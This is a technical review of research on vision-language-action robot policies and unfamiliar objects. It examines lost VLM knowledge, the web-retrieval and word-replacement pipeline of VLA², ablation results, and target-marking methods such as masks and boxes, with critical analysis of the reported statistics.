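### Lost knowledge

A VLM that recognised saucers before robot training may no longer do so afterwards, because that training does nothing to preserve abilities the demonstrations don't use. In an example from Lian and colleagues, the original VLM solved a mathematics problem, but the policy built from it responded to the same problem with meaningless text. The policy could no longer hold a conversation, even without an image.

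These examples have no scores and concern only text output, which robot training can ruin without harming a network's ability to recognise objects. Lian and colleagues' training method preserved the policy's ability to write and raised its successes with an unseen red block on a real robot from 2 to 9 out of 30. But the method also makes the policy rely more on its instructions, so the gain may not come from preserved knowledge at all.

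Some evidence suggests that the relevant information survives. Grant and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the late layers of five policies. The classifiers identified the kind of instruction each policy had received with over 99 percent accuracy, even when the instruction hardly affected the policy's behaviour. This is weak evidence because the kinds included blank and negated instructions, which are easy to distinguish. The stronger evidence is that, in four of the five policies, a targeted change to the VLM's activations made the robot choose the right task with no instruction, while random changes and changes for the wrong task did not. The VLM can therefore still represent a goal in a form that the action part uses, at least for tasks from training.

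Poor object selection can also occur without forgetting during fine-tuning. Emukpere and colleagues kept π0.5's VLM frozen, so their fine-tuning can't have erased anything from it, yet the policy grasped the right object in at most 18 percent of episodes. This is only weak evidence against lost knowledge as the cause, because the VLM may have lost knowledge earlier, during π0.5's own robot pretraining, and in many of the failed episodes the policy didn't grasp anything.

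A direct test would compare the original VLM with the fine-tuned one on the same simulator image. Because the fine-tuned one may be unable to answer in words, a tester can train a small classifier on each network's activations to predict where the saucer is, using some objects for training and others for testing. If neither classifier can locate the saucer, the simulator's picture may be too poor, as with the butter. If only the original VLM's classifier can, fine-tuning has probably erased the knowledge. If both can, the fine-tuned network still has the knowledge, but the policy doesn't use it to choose its movement.

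### From symptom to cause

Several causes can produce the same wrong movement, so each row gives the result that would separate one from the others.

| Symptom | Test | Telling result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm goes to an object's usual place | Move the object and keep its name; repeat with the original object | The arm goes to the old place both times | Memorised position |
| The robot does the scene's usual task whatever the instruction | Ask for another object in the scene, then remove the usual target | The new task succeeds more often once the usual target is gone | Ignored instruction |
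| The policy fails when an object has a new name | Change only the noun, in a scene with several trained tasks | Success falls although the object looks the same | The policy can't link the new word to the object |
| The policy fails when an object has a new look | Change only the look, then also move the object | Success falls with the new look alone | The policy doesn't recognise the object |
| The robot does a different task when the camera or background changes | Pair each task with a camera angle that training reserved for another | The robot does the task that matches the angle | Visual shortcut |
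| The robot grasps something although the named object is absent | Add training episodes in which the right action is to stay still | The robot stops when the object is absent and still completes feasible tasks | Missing refusals |
| The policy fails on a word or object that its original VLM knew | Look for the object's position in both networks' activations | Only the original network's activations reveal it | Lost knowledge |
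| The arm reaches the right object but doesn't pick it up | Leave only that object on the table | The grasp still fails | Movement error |

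## Translating unfamiliar objects into familiar ones with web retrieval

A policy that has learned to move "the plate" may fail with "the saucer", even though the movement is the same. One remedy is to translate the input so that the policy receives a name and an appearance closer to its training data. Zhao and colleagues built VLA² to do this and designed the Hard level, including the porcelain bowl, to test it. VLA² downloads pictures and text about an unfamiliar object from the web, finds the closest match among the objects named in the training instructions, and rewrites the instruction to use that name. It also overlays a coloured mask on the object's pixels in the camera images.

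The method assumes that policies handle simple properties such as colour better than facts about the world. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) supports this. In its tests, released policies could still use colour and shape, but most were close to chance on celebrities, traffic, living things and public information. Magma was the exception and did well on all four.

### From "blue white porcelain bowl" to "red-mask black bowl"

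For the instruction "put the blue white porcelain bowl on the stove", VLA² goes through these steps:

1. A planner splits the instruction into "pick up the blue white porcelain bowl" and "place the blue white porcelain bowl on the stove". The planner is GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a VLM with nine billion parameters. It also lists the bowl as the object to grasp and the stove as the location.
2. A detector, which returns a box around whatever a text query names, searches the first camera image for both. It finds the stove but not the bowl.
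3. A program downloads pictures of blue-and-white porcelain bowls from Bing and arranges six of them in a collage. The VLM receives the collage, the camera image and the name, and returns five keywords about properties such as colour, shape and size.
4. The detector searches again, using the name and the keywords together. This time it finds the bowl. If it had failed again, the bowl would have had no mask.
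5. A segmentation model, SAM 2.1, turns each box into a mask. The bowl becomes red and the stove blue, and a video tracker called Cutie updates the masks in every new frame.
6. The program checks each name against a list of the nouns in the fine-tuning instructions. "Stove" is on the list but "blue white porcelain bowl" isn't, so the VLM has to choose a replacement. Its evidence is the part of the camera image that shows the bowl, the collage, the keywords and up to four short texts from the web. It must copy one entry from the list exactly or answer NONE. It chooses "black bowl".
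7. OpenVLA receives the masked images and the instruction "pick up the red-mask black bowl", along with a statement of the whole task.
8. Every 20 time steps, a verifier judges from recent images whether the robot has finished the current step. The verifier is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller VLM. Once it answers yes, OpenVLA receives "place the red-mask black bowl on the blue-mask stove". If the arm gets stuck, a separate rule makes the robot lift its gripper and then try again.

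The bowl isn't black, but OpenVLA was trained on the words "black bowl". VLA² also stores the pictures, the keywords and the replacement, so it can skip the lookup when the same name appears again.

This remedy requires fine-tuning the policy once. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO demonstrations with the same kind of masks and step-by-step instructions. After that, a new object requires a lookup but no new demonstrations.

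### Results on the three levels

The average success rates, in percent:

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA² | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 97.2 | 86.0 | 60.0 | 81.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8 | 95.4 | 47.4 | 80.5 |
| π0-FAST | 98.0 | 75.2 | 45.8 | 73.0 |
| OpenVLA | 85.0 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 61.2 |

Zhao and colleagues describe VLA² as having the best overall average, but its lead over π0 is only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The gaps are larger at each difficulty level. VLA² trails π0 by about 11 points on Easy and 4 on Medium but leads by 16 on Hard, which is too large a lead to be chance on these ten tasks.

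VLA²'s advantage over the stronger policies comes from the tasks with a new noun. In the five Hard tasks where every object keeps its old noun, VLA² averages 81.6 percent, slightly below π0 and π0-FAST and about 11 points below OpenVLA-OFT. In the five tasks with a new noun, it averages 70.8 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for π0, the next best policy. In the task with the porcelain bowl on the stove, which keeps the old nouns, VLA² succeeds in 86 percent of episodes, far more often than OpenVLA but no more often than the other three policies.

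With OpenVLA's score on the original LIBERO-Goal tasks as the familiar level, VLA² recovers nearly all of the lost success:

$$R = \frac{76.2 - 32.0}{79.2 - 32.0} \approx 94\%.$$

The figure is high largely because OpenVLA is weak. A score of 76.2 would close only 57 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's gap and 45 percent of π0's. Nobody seems to have tested the lookup with either of those policies, so it's unknown whether they would score higher or lower than 76.2 with it. VLA² also scores 83.2 on the original LIBERO-Goal tasks, so about four points of its gain over OpenVLA may have nothing to do with unfamiliar objects. Perhaps the clearest measure is the drop from familiar to unfamiliar tasks, which is 7 points for VLA² and 47 for OpenVLA.

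### Which parts of the system matter

Zhao and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the Hard level. The success rates, in percent of 50 episodes per task:

| Hard task | Full system | No word replacement | No masks | No web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 96 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Open the middle drawer of the white cabinet | 78 | 74 | 52 | 82 |
| Open the top drawer and put the porcelain bowl inside | 62 | 26 | 58 | 58 |
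| Put the porcelain bowl on the stove | 86 | 90 | 88 | 92 |
| Put the porcelain bowl on top of the white cabinet | 86 | 86 | 64 | 78 |
| Push the saucer to the front of the stove | 84 | 54 | 78 | 82 |
| Put the porcelain bowl on the saucer | 88 | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| Put the moutai on the rack | 72 | 16 | 36 | 24 |
| Put the moutai on top of the white cabinet | 88 | 42 | 76 | 36 |
| Put the butter in the porcelain bowl | 22 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
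| Average | 76.2 | 51.2 | 64.8 | 65.2 |

Word replacement matters most. Without it, the overall average falls by 25.0 points, and the average for the five tasks with a new noun falls from 70.8 to 28.0 percent. Replacing "saucer" with "plate" gives the policy an instruction it has learned.

Removing web retrieval lowers the average by 11.0 points, almost entirely because the average on the two Moutai tasks drops from 80 to 30 percent. Across the other eight tasks, VLA² averages 75.25 percent with the web and 74.0 without it, a difference well within chance. Web retrieval therefore made a clear difference for only one object. The VLM probably already knows what a saucer and a porcelain bowl are, and the camera image shows it what they look like. A brand name is harder to connect to a bottle without help. The project illustrates its web search with the porcelain bowl, but the bowl reached the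 stove in 92 percent of episodes without the web and 86 percent with it.

The test also doesn't show which part of the lookup helped with Moutai, because "No web" removes the pictures, the web text and the stored results of earlier lookups together. One sentence explaining that Moutai is a bottled liquor might have been enough for the VLM to choose "wine bottle".

Removing the masks lowers performance by 11.4 points, mainly on the white cabinet and the Moutai bottle. This drop may overstate the masks' value, because OpenVLA had trained on masked images. Zhao and colleagues do not report training a separate version on plain images, so some of the drop could come from giving the policy a kind of image it wasn't trained for.

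The three losses also overlap, so they can't be read as separate shares of the improvement. The parts of the system depend on one another. Without web pictures, for instance, the detector may not find the bottle, which leaves the policy without a mask and the VLM with less evidence for choosing a name. For the Moutai on the rack, the losses are 56, 36 and 48 points, which add up to almost twice the full system's score of 72. The average losses also depend on the choice of objects. Web retrieval would matter more on a test with several brand names, and perhaps not at all on one made up of synonyms.

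An important missing comparison is word replacement alone with a stronger policy. OpenVLA-OFT already averages 92.4 percent on the five tasks with familiar nouns. If replacing "saucer" and "moutai" in the text raised its average on the other five from 2.4 to 60 percent, it would match VLA² without any masks, planner or verifier. That looks achievable. If OpenVLA-OFT scored 95 percent on both saucer tasks and zero on the butter task, it would need only 55 percent on the two Moutai tasks. It could still fall short if the Moutai bottle's appearance also causes failures.

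### Restoring familiar wording

Tests with reworded instructions give some idea of how much replacement alone could help. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports results on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark that rewords the LIBERO-Goal instructions and leaves the scenes unchanged. π0.5 succeeded in 73.6 percent of 4,092 episodes with reworded instructions, compared with a success rate of 93.0 percent with the original instructions. VLA-Adapter, a smaller policy, fell from 98.2 to 46.8 percent.

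Yin and Zhang then ran VLA-Adapter with a reworded instruction but, just before the last block of the action network, replaced the language model's output with its output for the original instruction. Success rose from 60 to 96 percent. This is evidence that a perfect translation back into the training wording would remove nearly all of the loss. Yin and Zhang interpret it as proof that the language model correctly encoded the new wording's meaning and that the failures arose in the action network. The experiment can't prove that, because the replacement supplies the original instruction in another form and might have worked equally well if the reworded one had been nonsense.

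Their other measurement is more direct evidence for the claim about understanding. They compared the movement produced by each reworded instruction with the movements produced by all ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the correct task 67.5 percent of the time for VLA-Adapter and 94.1 percent for π0.5, compared with 10 percent by chance. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports a similar pattern for synonyms of landmarks, the objects an instruction uses to specify a place. The policy still chose the right object but completed the task less often. Tests with an invented word, and with a synonym for a different landmark, indicated that the choice depended on the word's meaning. Some policies that fail with "saucer" may therefore partly understand the word, but replacing it with "plate" should help whether they do or not.

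Choosing the replacement takes some judgement, because a similar word can change the task. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* generated 2,000 rewordings of LIBERO instructions and rejected 118 after checking them. A language model judge caught 115 of these, and a sentence-similarity score caught only three. One rejected instruction replaced "place" with "drop", which changes the task even though the two sentences scored 0.93 for similarity. VLA² uses a VLM to choose names, which is probably safer than picking the word with the highest similarity score.

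A VLM can also choose a sensible phrase that the policy doesn't follow. Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy that often confused a hammer with other objects when the instruction named it, but responded correctly to "move down and grasp". Their method has a VLM propose several phrases, then learns which ones work by trial and error on the robot, in under 100 episodes. VLA² avoids those trials by accepting only names from the fine-tuning data, which is reasonable when the set of training instructions is small and known. For a policy trained on a million recordings, a word's presence in the data would be a much weaker sign that the policy responds to it correctly.

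Newer policies may need less help with ordinary synonyms. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* measured scores of 51 to 82 percent on LIBERO-Para for policies that had not trained on its rewordings. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports 81.1 percent for a policy with only 250 million parameters, against 91.4 percent on the original instructions, though it tested each rewording only once. Yin and Zhang raised VLA-Adapter to 70.9 percent by retraining its action network to take the instruction from a separate, frozen text encoder. LIBERO-Para rewords common objects and actions, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a policy would recognise a brand name, the kind of name for which the web lookup was useful.

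### The planner and verifier without the lookup

VLA² builds on *Agentic Robot* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which also combines a planner, OpenVLA and a verifier. *Agentic Robot* is designed for long tasks, in which one early mistake can ruin the later steps. GPT-4o splits the instruction into short steps, OpenVLA carries them out, and a fine-tuned VLM checks each one before the robot moves on. *Agentic Robot* averages 79.6 percent success on the four standard LIBERO suites, compared with OpenVLA's 76.5. Most of the gain comes from LIBERO-Long, where success rises from 53.7 to 61.6 percent. VLA² averages 80.1 percent and reaches 64.4 on LIBERO-Long, so its advantage over OpenVLA on familiar tasks probably comes mainly from the planner and verifier.

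Agentic Robot's planner and verifier did more harm than good on unfamiliar objects. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the system with their own choice of models and measured success rates of 83.8 percent on Easy, 48.6 on Medium and 26.2 on Hard. Plain OpenVLA did better on all three levels. On the task of pushing the saucer, OpenVLA succeeded in 84 percent of episodes and the reproduced system in none. According to Zhao and colleagues, the planner's short steps differed from the training instructions even more than the full sentence did. The verifier then kept marking the first step incomplete, so the robot never got to the second.

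Yang and colleagues had already seen how much damage a poor verifier can do. On LIBERO-Long, their system's success fell from 61.8 to 35.3 percent when they used a VLM that they had not fine-tuned for the job. That is well below the 53.7 percent of OpenVLA alone. The VLM failed to notice that the robot had finished a step, so the robot kept repeating it. (The same paper elsewhere puts the gain from fine-tuning at 7.8 points, which doesn't match these scores.)

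The reproduced system, which lacks VLA²'s masks, word replacement and web lookup, scores 26.2 percent on Hard, 50 points lower than VLA². The lookup doesn't account for all of that difference. Zhao and colleagues also removed the sentence that reminds OpenVLA of the whole task during each step, which they consider important for keeping instructions close to the training data. They did not test the effect of removing only that sentence. They also replaced GPT-4o with GLM, so the 26.2 percent is a better estimate of how VLA² would perform without its additions than of how the original Agentic Robot would perform.

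### Preparation for LIBERO

VLA² needs no demonstrations of a Moutai bottle, but it does need considerable preparation for LIBERO. Zhao and colleagues rendered 500 images from the four standard suites, drew boxes around the objects by hand and fine-tuned the detector on them. They also labelled LIBERO videos to train the verifier. The comparison policies had trained on LIBERO demonstrations but not on these labels. In a different kitchen, someone would have to label new images and videos or rely on general-purpose models. The 35.3 percent result on LIBERO-Long suggests that a general-purpose verifier could be a poor substitute.

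Even the prepared detector didn't solve the butter task, although its training images probably included butter, which appears in a LIBERO-Long task. Web pictures of butter can't restore detail that the camera image lacks.

The extra parts can also hurt performance on familiar objects. VLA² scores 86.2 percent on the standard LIBERO-Object suite, slightly below OpenVLA's 88.4. Zhao and colleagues blame the detector, which sometimes misses objects or boxes the wrong ones in images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the robot never completes the first step, the verifier doesn't let it continue. The 2.2-point difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that VLA² causes no loss on familiar tasks. The project page makes an exception for LIBERO-Object.

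Some of the planning may not be automatic either. If the VLM repeatedly fails to produce a usable plan, VLA² switches to handwritten rules for the specific task. The planner's permitted commands are picking up, placing, opening, closing and turning devices on or off. They don't include pushing, yet VLA² succeeds in 84 percent of episodes on the Hard task of pushing the saucer. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how the planner expresses that task or report how often VLA² used the handwritten rules.

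Zhao and colleagues also ran no tests on a real robot, and no independent team seems to have replicated the results as of early December 2026. The lookup might work better or worse in real scenes. Real kitchens have more clutter and worse lighting, but web photographs should look more like a real bowl than a simulated one. Zhao and colleagues attribute some detection errors to the mismatch between web pictures and simulator images.

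### Objects without a familiar counterpart

Word replacement works only if the training data include something close enough to the new object. A bottle of Moutai can become a "wine bottle" because the robot can pick up both in the same way. If no name on the list fits, the VLM should return NONE, and the policy then receives the unfamiliar word. A wrong match could be worse. If the VLM replaced "saucepan" with "black bowl", the policy might try to grasp the pan by its rim instead of its handle.

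The Hard level doesn't test how the robot handles new shapes, since its objects differ from the originals mainly in surface and name. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes real-world attempts with new shapes, such as a Coca-Cola can in place of a banana or a carrot. The system's VLM located the new objects precisely, but the robot still failed some tasks because it handled them inaccurately, so better pictures or a better name would not have prevented those failures.

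A replacement can also remove the information that distinguishes two objects. If a bottle of Moutai and a bottle of wine are on the same table, replacing "moutai" with "wine bottle" makes the instruction fit both, and only the mask shows which bottle the user meant. VLA² still attempts the replacement if the detector finds no box, and then nothing would distinguish the two. For a "pick up" step, the verifier is prompted to check whether the named object "or anything else" has left the surface, so it would probably count lifting the wrong bottle as success.

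*CarryOn* (2026), a system for robot assistants, also translates requests into instructions from a fixed list, but its planner may never substitute a different target object. If the object isn't there, the robot should report that it can't find it, because a person can correct that error, but the later parts of the system can't undo handling the wrong object. This rule doesn't necessarily conflict with VLA²'s replacement, which is meant to change only the object's name. But in a scene with similar objects, a new name is safe only if it comes with a correct mask.

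### Running time and reuse of memory

The average episode on the Hard level takes 135 seconds of computing time. OpenVLA uses 99 seconds, the planner 20, mask tracking 9 and the verifier 5. The vision and language modules, which perform the lookup, take about one second each. Zhao and colleagues report that their additions take an average of 10 seconds per episode across all the test suites, compared with a system that already has a planner and a verifier. On Hard, all the parts other than OpenVLA together take 36 seconds, or about 27 percent of the total.

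Average lookup times are low because VLA² usually reuses a stored result. The first time an unfamiliar name appears, the vision and language modules take about 20 seconds, roughly as long as the planner. If each module takes that long, a robot asked for Moutai for the first time would take about a minute to start moving. That may be acceptable for a household robot that encounters a few new objects a week, but not for one that sorts unfamiliar goods all day.

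Reusing lookups also makes the evidence for web retrieval weaker than it would be from the same number of independent episodes. The vision module averages 1.07 seconds per episode on Hard. If a new lookup takes 20 seconds and a repeated one takes almost no time, only about one episode in 20 included a new lookup. The 100 Moutai episodes with the full system may therefore depend on a few web searches and replacement decisions. If one search had returned poor pictures and the VLM had stored a bad name, dozens of episodes could have failed together. Zhao and colleagues cleared the memory of unfamiliar objects before each evaluation run, which is fair to the other systems but doesn't make the episodes within a run independent. A better test of retrieval than adding more episodes would be to repeat the lookup from scratch 20 or 30 times and count how often it yields the right box and name.

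### Photographs instead of a web search

A web search can't identify which cup a user means by "my cup". *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) therefore uses about five photographs of the object instead of web pictures. A detector finds every cup in the camera image, an image-matching network compares each one with the photographs, and each photograph counts as one vote for the cup it most resembles. The system then tints the winning cup red and changes "my cup" to "the red cup" in the instruction. The method otherwise resembles VLA², except that the policy stays frozen and has never trained on tinted images.

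Lee and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on a real robot arm, in scenes with one target and two lookalikes. Success rose from 30 to 80 percent when the robot had to select the right object, and from 18.8 to 58.8 percent when it had to pick the object up and put it somewhere. Each figure covers four tasks with 20 trials each, so gains this large are unlikely to be chance. They are the best available evidence that marking an unfamiliar object and renaming it can help outside a simulator, although these tests used known kinds of object and no web search.

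Written descriptions helped much less. Adding details from the photographs to the instruction raised success on the real selection tasks to at most 45 percent. In one simulated task, π0 picked up the user's pen holder in 8.5 percent of episodes without help, 9.1 percent with a long description and 60.3 percent with the tint and the new wording. In VLA²'s tests, by contrast, changing the words had the largest effect, probably because each Hard scene contains only one bottle and one plate, so a familiar noun is enough to identify the target. When there are three cups on the table, the word "cup" is already familiar to the policy but doesn't identify which cup is the target.

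Using photographs is also much faster. Finding and marking the object takes 0.26 seconds at the start of an episode, because the system does not search the web or generate text with a VLM. But the user has to supply the photographs and state what kind of object it is. A person asking for Moutai might not think to state the kind, which VLA² can work out for itself.

A robot that always works in the same room could combine the two approaches by looking up or photographing each object once. *Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (2026) proposes a lasting memory of this kind. The robot registers an object, such as a can of a particular brand of strawberry juice, and stores what the segmentation model SAM 3 needs to find it again. Later it retrieves the entry by its identification number, without a new search or description.

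For objects that the robot has never seen, the quality of the lookup depends on the VLM. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested whether VLMs could learn an invented visual concept from one example and a few counterexamples. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.90 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.89, but open Qwen3-VL models with two to eight billion parameters scored between 0.52 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This task is harder than describing six pictures of a named object, so VLA²'s nine-billion-parameter VLM may be adequate for porcelain bowls. Replacing it with a stronger model would be easy to test, since OpenVLA would need no further training.

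Better recognition would not prevent every failure. In the real-robot tests by Lee and colleagues, the system had marked the right object in about half of the remaining failures, but the policy then handled it badly. In the other half, the system had marked different objects in the images from different cameras.

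## Marking the target object with detectors and masks

Coloured masks are only one part of VLA², and removing them lowered its Hard score by 11 points. Other systems rely mainly on marking the target object. A detector trained on web images finds the object, and the policy learns to act on whatever is marked. In principle, a robot can pick up a stuffed whale without any demonstration of one, if the detector can find the whale and a movement from the demonstrations can lift it.

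### Early systems: adding a dot and erasing clutter

*Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Stone, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called MOO four months before RT-2. A detector searches the first image of an episode and returns a box around the target. MOO marks only the pixel at the centre of the box, giving it the value 1 in an extra image channel that is otherwise blank. If the task involves a second object, its pixel gets the value 0.5. MOO also deletes the objects' names from the instruction, which leaves little more than a verb such as "pick", and the marked pixels identify the objects instead.

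After training on demonstrations of 106 objects, MOO picked up familiar objects in 98 percent of attempts and unseen ones in 79 percent. When Stone and colleagues trained it on only 16 of the objects, success was still 88 percent on familiar objects but fell to 19 percent on unseen ones. A detector therefore doesn't remove the need for varied demonstrations, probably because the policy still has to learn how to grasp different shapes. The detector also needed help with names, so the developers wrote descriptions by hand, such as "blue soda can" for a Pepsi can. VLA² later used a web search and a VLM for roughly the same work.

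*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, which edits objects other than the target in the image and keeps the policy frozen. GPT-4o lists the objects that don't matter for the task, and a segmentation model outlines them. The system then blurs each one in turn and measures how much the policy's planned movement changes. If the average change is at least two millimetres, an image editor paints over the object.

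Octo succeeded 67 percent of the time on a carrot-and-plate task, and adding five irrelevant objects lowered that by 40 points. BYOVLA, which erases only some of the irrelevant objects, restored the original rate over 30 trials. Erasing all of them did not, perhaps because Octo was trained on cluttered scenes and the heavily edited image looked less like them. With OpenVLA, selective and complete erasure both raised success by 20 to 25 points over 15 trials each, so only the Octo result favours selective erasure. BYOVLA also doesn't make an unfamiliar target, such as a Moutai bottle, recognisable. It could help with one only by leaving fewer other objects to grasp.

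### Choosing a mark

The best mark depends on whether the policy has trained with it. Lee and colleagues, who used photographs to find a user's own cup, compared several marks on a frozen π0 in simulated scenes with lookalike objects. The average success rates on four tasks, in percent:

| What the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Half-transparent coloured mask and reworded instruction | 83.5 |
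| Opaque coloured mask | 65.8 |
| Tinted box | 47.2 |
| Circle | 40.5 |
| Numbered marker | 36.8 |
| Point | 32.0 |
| Arrow showing a path | 28.5 |
| No mark, original instruction | 22.5 |
| No mark, reworded instruction | 18.8 |
| Half-transparent mask, original instruction | 5.2 |

A frozen policy has learned from its demonstrations what "red" means, so it can follow "the red cup" to a cup with a red tint, but it has had no such training with dots or arrows. Lee and colleagues offer another explanation, that the tint continues to identify the object as the scene changes. In the last row, tinting the cup without changing "my cup" in the instruction made the policy perform worse than it did with no help.

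A policy trained with boxes can use them well. *Point What You Mean* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned π0.5 with a box drawn on the first overhead image, which the policy keeps receiving alongside the current images. In the harder test, the robot had to pick an egg from a tray that moved by up to ten centimetres during the attempt. It succeeded 80 percent of the time with the box, 37 percent with the box's coordinates written into the instruction instead, and 10 percent with everything in the image except the target blanked out. The surroundings evidently help the policy find the marked place again after it moves.

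That ability depended on two changes to the training images. Yu and colleagues shifted the marked images at random so that the policy couldn't rely on a box's absolute position, and success on the moving tray fell from 80 to 20 percent without these shifts. They also pasted patches of unrelated photographs inside the boxes so that the policy couldn't rely on an object's appearance. When they left the patches out, success in picking unseen objects fell from 92.5 to 60 percent.

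*VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts a crosshair on the object to pick up and a box around its destination. The policy receives both the original and marked images, and during training its VLM must also output the coordinates of the marks. On 24 simulated tasks with 50 trials each, the full system succeeded 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 48.8 percent for the same kind of policy without marks. Without the coordinate training, it succeeded 49.4 percent of the time, so the marks alone added almost nothing. *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (2026) likewise argues that a policy can receive a mask and still not attend to the masked object. Its method, FOCUS, uses the mask during training to direct the action-producing part of the network toward that object.

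*DexGraspVLA* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) feeds the mask to the policy through a separate small network instead of drawing it on the image. *Mask World Model* (2026) trains a policy to predict how masks will move. After training, the policy needs only ordinary camera images and no detector.

| Interface | What the policy must train on | What a wrong mark does |
|---|---|---|
| Point in an extra channel | Demonstrations with the point added | The robot may reach for the wrong place first, but sometimes recovers |
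| Crosshair or box | Demonstrations with the same marks | The robot probably takes the marked object, especially if the instruction says only "pick up" |
| Coloured mask | Nothing new, if the instruction names the colour | The robot handles the marked lookalike |
| Mask as a separate input | Demonstrations with masks | The robot probably grasps the marked object, because the controller doesn't receive the instruction |
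| Cropped picture of the target | Demonstrations with pictures in the instructions | The robot probably looks for the wrong object |
| Removal of distractors | Nothing new | A missed object stays in view; erasing the target by mistake would hide it from the policy |

MOO provides some evidence that a policy can recover from a misplaced dot. Stone and colleagues deliberately moved the dot in five tasks, with one attempt at each setting. The robot completed all five tasks with the dot at the object's centre, four with it elsewhere on the object, and three with it more than five centimetres away. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that the policy also used the rest of the image.

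### Results on unseen objects

DexGraspVLA has the largest test. It controls a robot hand with several fingers, which is harder than controlling a gripper. A VLM draws a box around the requested object, and the system turns the box into a tracked mask, much as VLA² does. Zhong and colleagues trained the policy on 2,094 demonstrations with 36 household objects, then tested it on another robot in another room. In scenes with about six objects each, it grasped 91.1 percent of 360 unseen objects on the first attempt. Across all 1,287 trials, including those with new backgrounds and lighting, it succeeded in 90.8 percent on the first attempt and 96.9 percent within three.

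These trials leave little doubt that the system can grasp unfamiliar objects, although the developers chose objects that the hand could hold. They don't show how much the masks contributed. In a separate comparison with 210 single-object trials, the system succeeded over 98 percent of the time with both familiar and unseen objects. Versions that retrained or replaced its frozen vision encoders succeeded at least 48 percentage points less often. This is evidence for frozen encoders, but it doesn't show the effect of the masks either, because all the versions received them.

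Yu and colleagues have a more direct comparison on a real two-armed robot, in 12 scenes with 30 trials each and up to two retries per trial. The success rates, in percent:

| Task | Box on the image | Detailed text | Text with a cropped picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick an unseen object | 92.5 | 57.5 | 86.7 |
| Pick an irregular lump of clay | 96.7 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Pick one of eight identical bottles | 94.3 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
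| Pick an egg from a given slot | 86.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Place a cup on a bare table | 95.0 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Place an egg in a given slot | 90.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

A cropped picture works nearly as well as a box for an unseen object because it shows what to look for, but it can't indicate which of eight identical bottles the user wants. Some percentages, including 92.5, can't come from 30 or 60 trials, so the exact counts are uncertain. Most of the differences are still far too large to be chance.

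The boxes in these trials were probably more accurate than those an automatic system would produce. Given a full description, VLMs found the right target only about 70 percent of the time among the bottles and 60 percent in the trays. The robot's success rates were much higher, which suggests that a person drew or indicated the boxes. If so, the 92.5 percent average across the six tasks measures how well the policy acts once the target is correctly marked, and leaves out the errors a robot would make in finding the target by itself.

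Wang and colleagues' system places its marks automatically in most tasks. On a real waste-sorting task, it succeeded 87.5 percent of the time with familiar objects, compared with 80 percent for the unmarked policy, and 85 percent of the time with new ones, compared with 63.3 percent. With eggs in colours absent from the demonstrations, it scored 75.0 percent and the unmarked policy 29.2. The gain was smaller in simulation. Across the 18 simulated tasks designed to test novel objects, the marked policy averaged about 53.7 percent and the unmarked one 50.4, a difference that could be chance. The marked policy did worse in two of the four groups that make up those tasks.

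FOCUS addresses a harder case, in which a robot hand must grasp one object from a dense pile of the same kind. FOCUS succeeded 58.4 percent of the time with unseen kinds of object, while all four baselines were below 31 percent. Comparison with Zhong and colleagues' results suggests that dense piles of similar objects remain difficult even when masks are used in training.

### Knowing the object but not the movement

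A mark can tell a policy where to act, but the policy may still choose the wrong action. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests this with a policy called w²VLA, which receives the object and the movement through separate inputs. A frozen VLM encodes the image patches and the object's name, and the patches that best match the name form a heatmap,

$$m = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{V e_{\text{obj}}}{0.05}\right),$$

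where $V$ holds the patches and $e_{\text{obj}}$ the name. The softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to 1, and the small divisor concentrates them on the best matches. The heatmap acts as a soft mark. The network first adjusts its estimate of the robot's state using this location, then adjusts it again using the name of the movement.

In one test, the demonstrations showed the robot rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards. The developers then asked it to rotate the banana. They ran four such scenarios, with 16 demonstrations for each original pairing of object and movement and six attempts at each combination. An attempt earned up to three points, for the right object, the right movement and completing the task. With the pairings swapped, w²VLA earned 91.7 percent of the points, compared with 95.1 percent on the original pairings. π0.5 fell from 95.8 to 38.2 percent,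 and OTTER, another policy with a frozen VLM, fell from 93.8 to 30.6 percent.

The two other policies usually went to the right object but performed the movement paired with that object in training. A box around the banana would not have corrected the movement. However, the comparison uses very little training data, and π0.5 might separate objects from movements better with more varied demonstrations.

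When the developers replaced the corn and eggplant in one scenario with unseen objects, such as a soda can and a tube of toothpaste, w²VLA's score fell by 8.3 points. It performed the requested movement every time, but its completion rate fell by 16.7 points, which is two attempts if this test also had 12. The developers attribute every lost completion to the new object's shape, which required a path the policy hadn't learned. Stone and colleagues had predicted the same problem for MOO in 2023.

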